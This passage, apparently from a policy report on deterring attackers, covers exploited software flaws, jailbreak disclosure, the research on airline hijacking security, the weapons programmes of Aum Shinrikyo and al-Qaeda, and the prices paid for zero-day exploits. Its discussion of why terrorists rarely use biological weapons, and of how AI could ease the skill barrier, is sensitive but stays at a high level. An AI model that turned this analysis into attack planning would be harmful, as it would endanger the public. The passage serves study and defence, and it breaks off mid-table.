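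So far, the number of exploited flaws has not risen as fast as the number of newly disclosed ones. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Garrity puts newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of newly published ones in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of exploited flaws matters more than the percentage, because the same percentage of twice as many disclosures would mean twice as many exploited flaws. That number rose by 10% from the previous six months. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as in earlier years.

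This fits the work-averse attacker, who takes only what he needs, however much is available. But exploitation often begins months or years after disclosure, so some of the flaws published in 2026 will still become targets. Google's narrower count rose from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a monthly rate two-thirds higher. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already public.

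The case for immediate publication is weaker for jailbreaks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a reported method for all users at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update, so a private report can achieve most of what publication would if the developer acts on it. Publication may still be the only way to pressure a developer that ignores reports, or to warn several developers whose models share the same weakness. If people run their own downloaded copies of the model, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

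## Aircraft hijacking: whether security measures deter terrorists

Attackers with a political cause are the hardest to deter, because some of them value success more than their own lives. After the September 2001 attacks, many officials and scholars thought deterring terrorists was hopeless. They gave three reasons: terrorists are irrational, so they don't weigh losses against gains; they are willing to die, so punishment doesn't frighten them; and they have no known location to strike back at.

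*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) answers each objection. The best evidence comes from aircraft hijacking. People hijacked planes for money, for a free trip to Cuba and for political causes, so researchers can compare how attackers with different motives responded to the same security measures.

### Can a threat reach someone who is willing to die?

Trager and Zagorcheva answer the objection that terrorists are irrational by arguing that terrorist groups rank their goals and choose methods that serve them. Groups have even worked with partners whose beliefs they oppose. Deterrence can work on a group that calculates imperfectly, as long as what it stands to gain and lose has enough influence on what it does.

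Arguably the most serious objection to deterrence is that some terrorists are willing to die. A threat won't stop a man who is about to blow himself up, but a large attack also needs financiers, suppliers and hosts, and many of these people have something to lose. They are easier to deter early on, when the attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 units and would lose 400 if the police caught him. If the plan has a 10% chance of success, a 2.5% risk of getting caught is enough to cancel his expected gain. If it has an 80% chance, the risk would have to be 20%.

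A state can also threaten a group's cause instead of its members. Many groups with international links care most about a conflict at home, and a powerful state can offer to stay out of that conflict if they don't help the state's enemies. In the decision rule, the punishment *S* is now damage to the cause, which matters most to the most committed members. The offer has to be believable, because a group that expects the state to attack it anyway gains nothing by holding back.

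This also partly answers the third objection, because a state can help the government that a group is fighting, or restrict the group's fundraising, without finding every member.

*Discouraging Terrorism* (2002), a National Research Council report by a panel of American experts, is more sceptical, concluding that direct threats were "of limited utility". A threat works only if the other side hears it, fears it and believes it. Terrorists in hiding avoid communicating with their enemies and distrust what they hear, and some would welcome retaliation because it wins them supporters.

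The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The panel mainly considered Islamic terrorists who attack Americans, and Trager and Zagorcheva accept that parts of al-Qaeda, whose aims rule out a bargain, cannot be deterred. They also warn that such a group may pause its attacks to prepare a bigger one, and a government could easily mistake the pause for deterrence.

### Two armed groups in the Philippines

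Trager and Zagorcheva test their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim autonomy in the southern Philippines. In 2000, the Philippine army overran the MILF's main camp, but it fought on. According to intelligence sources, the group had let foreign militants train in its camps at Osama bin Laden's request.

After September 2001, the US threatened to put the MILF on its list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad, and to withhold $30 million in aid from the group's region. Meanwhile, the Philippine government was negotiating over some of the group's political demands, so the MILF had more to lose. In November 2002, the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in Southeast Asia. It later gave the army information about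 other armed groups on its territory.

The two governments used force against another group, Abu Sayyaf. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings.

This contrast is suggestive, but the groups wanted different things. Trager and Zagorcheva describe Abu Sayyaf as motivated mainly by ransom money, so it had less of a political cause that others could threaten. The MILF may also have had little wish to help al-Qaeda by then, since it had condemned the September 2001 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the US. In October 2003, almost a year after the MILF made its promise, American officials were still telling it to cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah.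 The MILF did not give up its own rebellion, so at most the threats stopped it from helping other groups.

### The rise and fall of hijacking

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts 124 hijackings of American airliners from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts. There was one in 1973 and ten from 1974 to 1976.

Until 1972, most of these hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. Then, in November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper collected a $200,000 ransom and escaped by parachute. Seventeen others tried to copy him, and all failed. Three died, and courts gave the eleven who went to prison an average of 43 years. Cooper's ransom averages about $11,000 per attempt across all 18. The attempts stopped by the end of 1972, before airports began searching every passenger. Aircraft makers had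 also modified the rear doors to prevent parachute jumps, so hijackers who wanted money had several reasons to give up.

At first, airport security was almost invisible. Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, describes how airlines used their political influence to block anything that might inconvenience customers. So when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a task force in 1969, it needed methods most travellers wouldn't notice. Its chief psychologist studied more than seventy past cases to work out what hijackers had in common. Because hijackers wouldn't notice such checks either, the checks were unlikely to deter them.

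From January 1973, airlines had to screen every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. In February, the FAA required police at passenger checkpoints, and the US and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers.

To estimate how many hijackings these changes prevented, Landes used data up to the end of 1972 to measure how hijackers responded to the risks of arrest, prison and long sentences. He then forecast how many hijackings would have happened from 1973 to the autumn of 1976 without compulsory screening, if the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. His summary gives 41 to 67 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred, though the highest figure in the body of his paper is 60. On the summary's estimates, the measures prevented 79% to 86% of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened.

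US hijackings might also have fallen because hijacking went out of fashion. Landes checked this by using foreign hijackings as a measure of the fashion. He estimated that halving foreign hijackings during the peak years would have been accompanied by a 15% to 19% fall in US hijackings, while raising the chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have cut them by 55% to 63%. His lower forecasts already allow for the decline abroad, so fashion probably explains only part of the fall.

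Landes also reports that courts sent about a quarter of the adult hijackers whom police caught to mental institutions. If irrational hijackers like these could not be deterred, their share should have risen after 1972, as other hijackers gave up. It fell instead, from 15 of 60 to 2 of 12, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

### Comparing terrorists with other hijackers

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated terrorists from other hijackers, which Landes had not done. They used records of 1,101 attempts around the world from 1931 to 2003, but their main analysis covers the period before 1986, for which they had fuller information on 828 attempts. They counted a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers used or threatened violence to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal.

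They used hazard modelling, which estimates how likely a new attempt is at any given moment after the last one, and how conditions such as new security measures change that likelihood. Their published estimates imply these changes in the rate of new attempts after the measures of early 1973:

| Hijacking attempts | Number | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights from the US | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
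| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | −84% to −11% |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

The fall was statistically significant in every group except terrorists. Cuba had also made hijacking a crime in October 1970. After that, attempts fell by about 39% on flights from the US and 34% on flights diverted to Cuba, but the law had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings or on non-terrorist hijackings as a whole.

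An FAA order for tighter screening in January 1972 did not reduce attempts on American flights. Dugan and colleagues suggest this was because hijackers noticed these checks less easily than the later metal detectors and police. But the order coincided with a significant fall of about 40% in attempts on flights from other countries, where it didn't apply. Other changes at the same time probably caused that fall, and some of the falls after 1973 may also have had causes other than security measures.

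The 1973 measures also made hijackings more likely to fail. For a typical attempt on a flight from the US, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.30 to 0.05. In the simple rule that Dugan and colleagues use, a person hijacks a plane if

*p* × benefits > (1 − *p*) × costs

where *p* is the chance of success and the costs are those of failure. At 0.30, hijacking is worthwhile if success is worth more than 2.3 times what failure would cost. At 0.05, it has to be worth more than 19 times as much. Few people who want a ransom or a trip to Cuba would accept those odds.

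However, the fall in recorded attempts overstates deterrence, because some of it is due to prevention. The data generally leave out anyone stopped before the boarding area, so a man arrested with a gun at the metal detector usually doesn't count as an attempted hijacker.

### Why "no significant effect" is weak evidence

Dugan and colleagues' best estimate is that the measures reduced terrorist attempts by 47%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%. If the measures had done nothing, chance would produce a fall of at least 47% about 6% of the time, just above the 5% they allowed for a significant result. These data don't support their firm conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist attempts.

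The evidence that terrorists and other hijackers responded differently is even less certain, and Dugan and colleagues call it weak. If both groups had responded equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 43% of the time. If terrorist attempts had really fallen by 63%, as non-terrorist attempts did, a test with this much uncertainty would still have missed the effect about one time in five.

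The data are also a poor test of whether American airport security deters terrorists, because only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the US. Dugan and colleagues had no records of when other countries introduced security measures, so they used the American dates for flights everywhere. In their model, a plane leaving Beirut in 1975 counts as covered by the 1973 measures, whatever checks Beirut's airport made. If many foreign airports installed metal detectors years later, or used them badly, the model would make detectors look less effective than they were.

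Researchers also cannot tell from these data which measure mattered most. Governments introduced six major measures in under two and a half years, three of them in January and February 1973. Dugan and colleagues had to treat those three as one. The fall in hijackings of American flights could have come from the metal detectors, the police, the agreement with Cuba or all of them together.

Their measure of success also suits ordinary criminals better than terrorists. Following the FAA, they counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and were not immediately arrested or killed. By that definition, the attacks of September 2001 failed. A group that wants publicity can get it even if the police storm the plane. Much of its reward is then part of *V*, the value of the attempt itself in the decision rule, so a lower chance of reaching the destination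 matters less to the group.

Terrorists may also have been harder to stop because they were better equipped, whatever they felt about the risks. *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) classified 122 of 1,019 hijackings as terrorist. Terrorists carried out 34% of the hijackings with five or more hijackers, but 4% of those with one. The paper cites an earlier study by Ariel Merari, which found that authorities were less likely to thwart terrorist groups than individuals. A group can send someone to study an airport's security or choose an airport with less of it. If terrorist groups did this, the measures reduced *p* less for them than for someone acting alone, and it would be rational for them to respond less.

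Terrorist hijackings eventually became rare. Fahey and colleagues counted no more than 12 in any year, and few after the mid-1980s. From year to year, terrorist hijackings tended to rise and fall with other hijackings (a correlation of 0.58). Both kinds of hijacker may have responded to security, or both may have followed a fashion, and the correlation doesn't show which. But it suggests that terrorists were influenced by some of the same things as other hijackers.

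### Success bred imitation

Making hijackings fail can also reduce the number of later attempts. Dugan and colleagues describe Robert Holden's study of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which found that successful hijackings led to more of the same kind. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, half of them within about 60 days, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two, half within about 44 days. Holden detected no imitation of failed hijackings.

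Holden's figures imply that stopping one hijacker also prevents some of the attempts that others would have made in imitation. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of success for a hijacking to Cuba fell from 0.90 to 0.43 after the 1973 measures. At 0.90, each attempt leads to an average of 0.68 more, which lead to others in turn, for an average total of about 3.1 attempts, counting the first. At 0.43, the average total is 1.5. The total would halve even if no potential hijacker feared metal detectors, because there would be fewer successes to copy. For ransom hijackings, the chain would keep growing if more than half succeeded.

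The calculation assumes that the imitators would not have attempted a hijacking without an earlier one to copy. Some might already have been planning a hijacking and only brought it forward. Successful hijackings could also come in bursts because security was weak at the time. But Dugan and colleagues also found that, over a much longer period, attempts became more frequent after several successes close together.

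They did not find this among terrorists, though their definition of success may again have hidden it. Other research suggests that terrorism can spread. *Dynamics of terrorism* (Hamilton and Hamilton, 1983) modelled how attacks incited further violence in 16 countries from 1968 to 1978. It found some evidence that this process was harder to reverse in democratic, richer and better-educated societies, possibly because governments elsewhere could use repression more freely.

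### From hijacking to kidnapping and assassination

A terrorist who gives up hijacking may attack in another way. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly data on different kinds of attack by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. It found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

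The decision rule predicts this if the best alternative, *A*, is another attack. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that have limited resources and switch methods when one becomes more expensive.

Threats of punishment had less effect. Enders and Sandler found that two tougher US laws in 1984 and the bombing of Libya in 1986 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. In an earlier paper, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the laws and the bombing with metal detectors and embassy security, and found that metal detectors were the most successful.

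Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings by terrorists, whereas Dugan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. The results are compatible because Dugan and colleagues' best estimate was also a large fall in these hijackings. The studies also covered different attacks, since Enders and Sandler looked only at transnational terrorism. Together, the studies make it more likely than not that airport security reduced terrorist hijackings.

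The evidence that terrorists switched methods is weaker. Kidnappings and assassinations could have increased after 1973 for other reasons, such as new groups or new conflicts, and a comparison over time can't fully rule this out. Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarises a systematic review as finding that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may displace attacks to other types. It also reports an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, calls airport security "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings.

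Even if displacement happened, the number of attacks doesn't show whether people became safer, because a hijacking may end with every passenger unharmed, while a successful assassination always kills someone. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who avoided protected buildings and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but harmed more people.

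One way to avoid displacement is to improve the lawful alternatives. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of research, lists making non-violent action easier as one policy governments can use, along with making attacks harder and destroying terrorists' assets. A metal detector makes only one kind of attack harder, but if a group could pursue its cause through elections or negotiations, every kind of attack would become less attractive. This would work only for groups whose aims politics could at least partly satisfy, such as the MILF, for which negotiations might have done so.

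Displacement can also be a sign that a defence is working. In 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, partly because it thought they were easier targets than better-protected American sites in the Middle East. Some analysts concluded from this that protecting targets is futile, but Trager and Zagorcheva reply that terrorists would have more reason to attack if they could easily hit the targets they value most. An attack on a second-choice target can still be deadly, as the embassy bombings were, so protecting one target makes people safer overall only if the attack that replaces it does less harm or is more likely to fail.

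## Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda: how terrorists choose weapons

Terrorists who gave up hijacking seem to have turned to kidnapping and assassination, which they could carry out with ordinary guns and bombs. Few terrorists have tried chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (unconventional weapons). This is puzzling, because the deadliest of these weapons could kill far more people than a hijacked plane, and punishment is unlikely to deter someone who accepts prison or death.

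Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda went further than most terrorist groups in trying to make weapons for mass killing. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent about five years on the effort and attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Al-Qaeda ran a small biological weapons programme in Afghanistan until late 2001.

### A rich cult that kept failing

Much of the detail about Aum's biological programme comes from the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and wrote to them for a report published by the think tank CNAS (2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises the findings and adds his own assessment in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The leaders were recalling events from many years earlier, and some were on death row, so their accounts may not be fully reliable.

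Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, including scientists, and Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), puts its donations at hundreds of millions of dollars. Asahara predicted an apocalypse and eventually decided the cult should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, on which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. In the decision rule, the defeat made the cult's lawful alternative, *A*, look worse, though many parties lose elections without turning to violence.

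Later that year, Aum released what it hoped was a biological weapon at several places, including near Japan's parliament, but nobody fell ill. It tried a different biological weapon in 1992 and 1993, then returned to the first, and failed both times.

According to Bleek, the cult had so many problems that solving one would only have exposed it to the next. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience of the work. Danzig said at the report's launch that such experience matters more in biology than in chemistry, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The programme was also badly run. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and Asahara changed priorities on a whim. The cult pursued plasma guns, earthquake machines and a plan to mine uranium in Australia as well.

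Secrecy further lowered Aum's chance of success, *p*. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that police could trace a purchase after an attack. The fear of being caught didn't stop the cult from attacking, but it kept it from using the most reliable way to get what it needed. This resembles the restrictive deterrence that researchers saw in computer intruders who found a warning banner.

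In autumn 1990, police interrupted the programme without knowing it existed when they arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive its biological work until 1992. No raid came, and Bleek thinks the lack of consequences emboldened the group. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

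Aum worked on chemical weapons at the same time and relied on them more as its biological efforts failed. It used sarin in 1994 and again on 20 March 1995 in the Tokyo subway, where the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Bergen considers 13 deaths a small number for such a wealthy group attacking a crowded, enclosed place.

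A profit seeker would have given up long before. But *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) describes Asahara's attraction to these weapons as almost fetishistic, so the attempt itself probably had a high value, *V*, for him. Members of his inner circle had taken part in murders, including that of a follower who wanted to leave, so they risked prison or death if they quit. The biological failures eventually led Asahara to conclude that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

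### Al-Qaeda's small biological programme

The same repeated public American warnings that biological weapons were easy to make led al-Qaeda's leaders to take an interest in them. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Pita and Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center. It came from two computers that a journalist bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan, and which the seller said were from Atef's office.

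One of these warnings may have come from the US Secretary of Defense, William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax could devastate Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum's attack in Tokyo. Both accounts could be true. If Zawahiri meant what he wrote, officials who wanted to prepare the public for an attack had led a possible attacker to expect a larger payoff, *B*, and a higher chance of success, *p*.

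Zawahiri and Atef budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme. Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest approach. But the Pakistani microbiologist who took on the work achieved little and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The next man in charge, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. In late 2001, the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar. Sufaat tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but a scientist he approached refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

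It is unclear how far al-Qaeda had got. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first thought. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that only the invasion stopped it. Even if that is true, the programme could have been years away from a weapon. Sufaat told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work had succeeded, but he had an obvious reason to say so even if it had not.

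While al-Qaeda's biological programme struggled, the same leaders were preparing the hijackings of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people without any unconventional weapon. The group's best alternative to a biological attack was therefore a different kind of attack that it knew how to organise.

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda has carried out no unconventional attack on the US because American and allied intelligence services broke up laboratories and killed or captured specialists, not because the group lacked ambition or ability. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, the former CIA officer Mowatt-Larssen argued that its leaders could have carried out small attacks but were holding out for weapons that would cause mass casualties, Deccan Herald reported. Both views rest partly on the judgement of people who fought al-Qaeda, and Harmouch runs a security consultancy, but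 al-Qaeda's own publications do show continuing interest in unconventional weapons.

Islamic State provides a partial test of how much this pressure mattered. At its height, it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chemical weapons dozens of times, but Bergen judges that they were only slightly more sophisticated than its predecessor's. Even with money and territory under its control, it did not produce a weapon of mass destruction. But it was also fighting a war and under air attack, so it still faced pressure.

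Some of al-Qaeda's leaders wanted these weapons partly for deterrence. In November 2001, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The claim that it had them was almost certainly false. Saif al-Adel, now its de facto leader, wrote in a 2023 book that possessing such weapons was essential, even if their use would depend on the enemy's actions. These statements are propaganda, but they show why a group might prefer to bluff, since it can frighten its enemies without paying for a weapon or finding out that the weapon doesn't work.

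### How many have tried

Bluffs are common in the historical data. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study he revised in 2001, looked for every publicly reported case since 1900 in which somebody used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. He confirmed 180 cases:

| How far it went | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 |
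| Interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Acquired an agent and used or tried to use it | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 |

Only one of the five terrorist groups that used or tried to use a biological agent is known to have harmed people. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning to stop them voting in a local election. It was the most successful biological attack by terrorists in a century, although nobody died and the group apparently wasn't trying to kill anyone.

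Carus's data end in 2000, before someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians. More recent data cover all unconventional weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017, including plots that never became attacks. Its successor, described in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025), contains 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of the attacks were biological.

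Biological plots became attacks much less often than chemical ones. Binder's percentages imply that about 132 events involved a biological agent and 456 a chemical one, with some involving both. About 21% of the biological events became attacks, compared with 52% of the chemical events. Biological plots may be harder to complete, or more of them may have been idle interest.

Formal groups were behind 64% of the events, individuals 14% and small independent cells 8%; the perpetrators of the rest are unknown. Islamists accounted for 199 events, ethnic nationalists for 126 and cults for 44. At least 43% of the attacks were in or near an active insurgency, which means many of the attackers were closer to soldiers at war than to people plotting in secret.

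These attacks are known to have killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845 over 35 years. The Tokyo attack alone may account for more than 90% of the injuries. Attacks have become less common since about 2000, despite surges during the wars in Iraq and Syria, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

The databases rely on public sources, so they miss plots that nobody discovered and may even miss some attacks. The Japanese authorities failed to notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990, and a less famous group's failures might never have become public. The data are therefore better evidence that few attacks succeed than that few people try.

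### Why so few

The simplest explanation is that guns, bombs and vehicles are easier to use. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. The anthrax letters killed five, although the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading government researcher on biological weapons, sent them. The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* quotes the terrorism scholar Brian Jenkins, who wrote in 1985 that terrorists "appear to be more imitative than innovative".

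Suppose an attacker thinks a shooting has an 80% chance of success and would kill 20 people if it succeeded, or 16 on average. A biological attack with a 2% chance of success would have to kill more than 800 people to look better to him. If the chance rose to 10%, it would have to kill more than 160. This assumes he cares about the average result, whereas an attacker who wants at least 10,000 deaths would not consider the shooting.

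Plotters do switch to easier methods. Binder's data include 32 unconventional plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a conventional plot. Binder suggests that a government might sometimes do better not to discourage plotters from pursuing an unconventional weapon, if they would be more likely to succeed with a bomb. That would be dangerous, because it depends on the weapon remaining difficult to make.

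Fear of failure may also put groups off a weapon, even if their members are willing to die for the cause. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, argues that terrorist groups are somewhat averse to risk. They have limited money and time, and may be unable to test an unfamiliar weapon before relying on it.

Groups with political aims also risk losing supporters. Forest points out that such an attack could make a group look like deranged murderers instead of fighters for a legitimate cause. Gurr and Cole (2000), in *Strategic and Political Disincentives to Using NBC Weapons*, similarly look for the disincentives in a group's political goals and strategy. This helps explain why groups that want a state or a share of power hold back, but it explains little about a cult that expects the world to end.

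Moral limits may restrain many people who would otherwise join such a plot, but they did not restrain the two groups that tried hardest. Bin Laden called acquiring these weapons a religious duty. Aum moved from killing individuals to attempting mass murder with little sign of moral hesitation. If a taboo had been the main restraint on other groups, Aum's attack should have weakened it and inspired imitators, but few groups followed outside the wars in Iraq and Syria. Aum's disappointing results may have discouraged them, however, so the taboo may still have mattered.

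The last explanation is that very few people have both the intent and the skill. Carus found plenty of evidence that some people wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the ability. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had gone to university, where engineering was their most common subject. But an engineering degree is of limited use for biological work, and Aum's experience suggests that even a degree in a related subject is not enough.

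These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the necessary skill became much easier to acquire, as it might with help from AI:

| Main obstacle today | What should happen if skill is no longer scarce |
|---|---|
| Few people have both intent and skill | Attacks rise quickly among people who already want mass casualties |
| Fear of failure | Attacks rise once attackers believe they would work, perhaps after somebody else succeeds |
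| Conventional weapons are easier | Little changes until the new weapon looks better than a gun or bomb, then many attackers switch |
| Loss of supporters | Political groups still hold back, but cults and lone attackers may not |
| Moral limits | Attacks rise only among people who already accept mass killing |
| Pressure from police and armies | Plots need fewer people and less time, so the authorities discover fewer of them |

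Forest offers some evidence against expecting a rapid rise in attacks. By 2012, businesses around the world were producing and selling more of the relevant materials and technology, yet attacks and plots had not increased meaningfully. But materials are not much use without skill, so making skill less scarce could have a larger effect.

The obstacles also depend on one another. Suppose there are 1,000 violent groups, of which 50 want to kill on a mass scale. Ten of those could withstand losing supporters. One of the ten prefers an unconventional weapon to guns and bombs, and it has a 5% chance of acquiring the skill to make one. The expected number of successful programmes is 0.05. If every group could acquire the skill, the expected number would rise to one. But the other nine may have chosen guns and bombs only because the alternative was too difficult. If four of them switched, there would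 be five successful programmes, a hundred times the original number.

The figures are invented, but the two cases suggest this kind of dependence is real. Al-Qaeda had the intent but put very little money into its biological programme, and its leaders might have invested more if they had expected quick results. Aum invested heavily despite poor results, so more skill alone might have made it far deadlier.

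### Lone attackers and reluctant helpers

A group can divide the work and pay for it, but each extra member adds to the risk of discovery, as with game crackers. A lone attacker avoids that risk and has no organisation or supporters to protect, but he has to supply all the skill himself. Binder finds that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare among non-state attackers and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Less ambitious killings need far less training. In his data on individual offenders, 12 people acting alone killed at least five victims each and 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education.

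An insider such as Ivins already has the skill, so making knowledge harder to obtain won't stop him. But the threat of punishment may deter him more easily than it would a suicide bomber. The anthrax letters contained slogans such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great", which suggests that the sender wanted to mislead investigators and avoid getting caught. Carus found that nearly all bioterrorists tried to keep their use of biological agents secret, sometimes because the plan depended on victims believing the outbreak was natural. If fear of arrest was part of the reason, a better chance of tracing an attack to its source would raise *q* for people who have few colleagues to betray them.

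As in other terrorist plots, suppliers and helpers usually have more to lose than the attackers. A state that gave a terrorist group a biological weapon would risk massive retaliation if anyone found out, and Pita and Gunaratna knew of no state that had done so. The threat of losing a career or business might be enough to deter a scientist or legitimate supplier. The Indonesian scientist's refusal helped stop Sufaat from restarting his work, although we don't know whether the scientist was afraid, disapproved or thought the plan was hopeless.

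Other helpers are harder to deter. Many of Aum's ordinary members probably didn't know what they were helping to make, and threats can't deter people from joining a plot they don't know about. Aum also found at least one sympathiser willing to provide biological material, though what he provided appears to have been harmless.

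## State-sponsored attackers: large budgets and political costs

Aum Shinrikyo had to hide its work from the police and raise its own money. People who hack for a government have protection from their own police and funding from a state that can wait years for results. Most state hacking is meant to collect intelligence, but some is meant to coerce other countries. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of US energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt these services in a future conflict.

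### Budgets instead of margins

A ransomware gang can compare its income with its costs, but an agency that reads a foreign ministry's messages can't easily say what they are worth. Politicians set its budget, and it buys the most useful operations it can afford. Suppose it has $50 million for exploits. At $1 million each, it can buy fifty. If the price rises to $5 million, it can buy only ten and will save them for its most valuable targets. The agency still hacks, but the other forty targets are safe unless it finds a cheaper way in.

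Casey distinguishes an organisation's motive from that of the individual working for it. A state-employed hacker draws a salary even if an operation fails. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, so his expected punishment, *qS*, is close to zero as long as he stays at home. An effective punishment has to fall on the state, for example through sanctions or the loss of a trade deal.

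### What an unknown flaw costs

State hackers often get in with stolen passwords or published flaws. For well-protected targets, they may need a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that isn't yet public. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw is worth only what a particular buyer expects to gain from lasting access, minus the cost of finding the flaw, turning it into a working exploit and keeping it secret.

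Brokers buy exploits and resell them to governments. In September 2016, the broker Zerodium tripled its top price for breaking into an up-to-date iPhone, from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*). By April 2024, its rival Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million. The Russian broker Operation Zero had already offered $200,000 to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits in 2023 (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). In August 2025, a new company in the United Arab Emirates also advertised prices of up to $20 million.

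These are offers, and a broker can advertise a huge sum to attract sellers and then pay most of them far less. But lawful buyers seem to pay much less. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Google's largest bounty was $605,000, paid in 2022 for an exploit that combined five Android flaws. Google's bounties in 2025 totaled about $17 million, less than the maximum Operation Zero had offered for a single exploit.

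Rising prices have not made zero-day attacks rare. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give Google's latest yearly count of zero-days that attackers used:

| Zero-days used in attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
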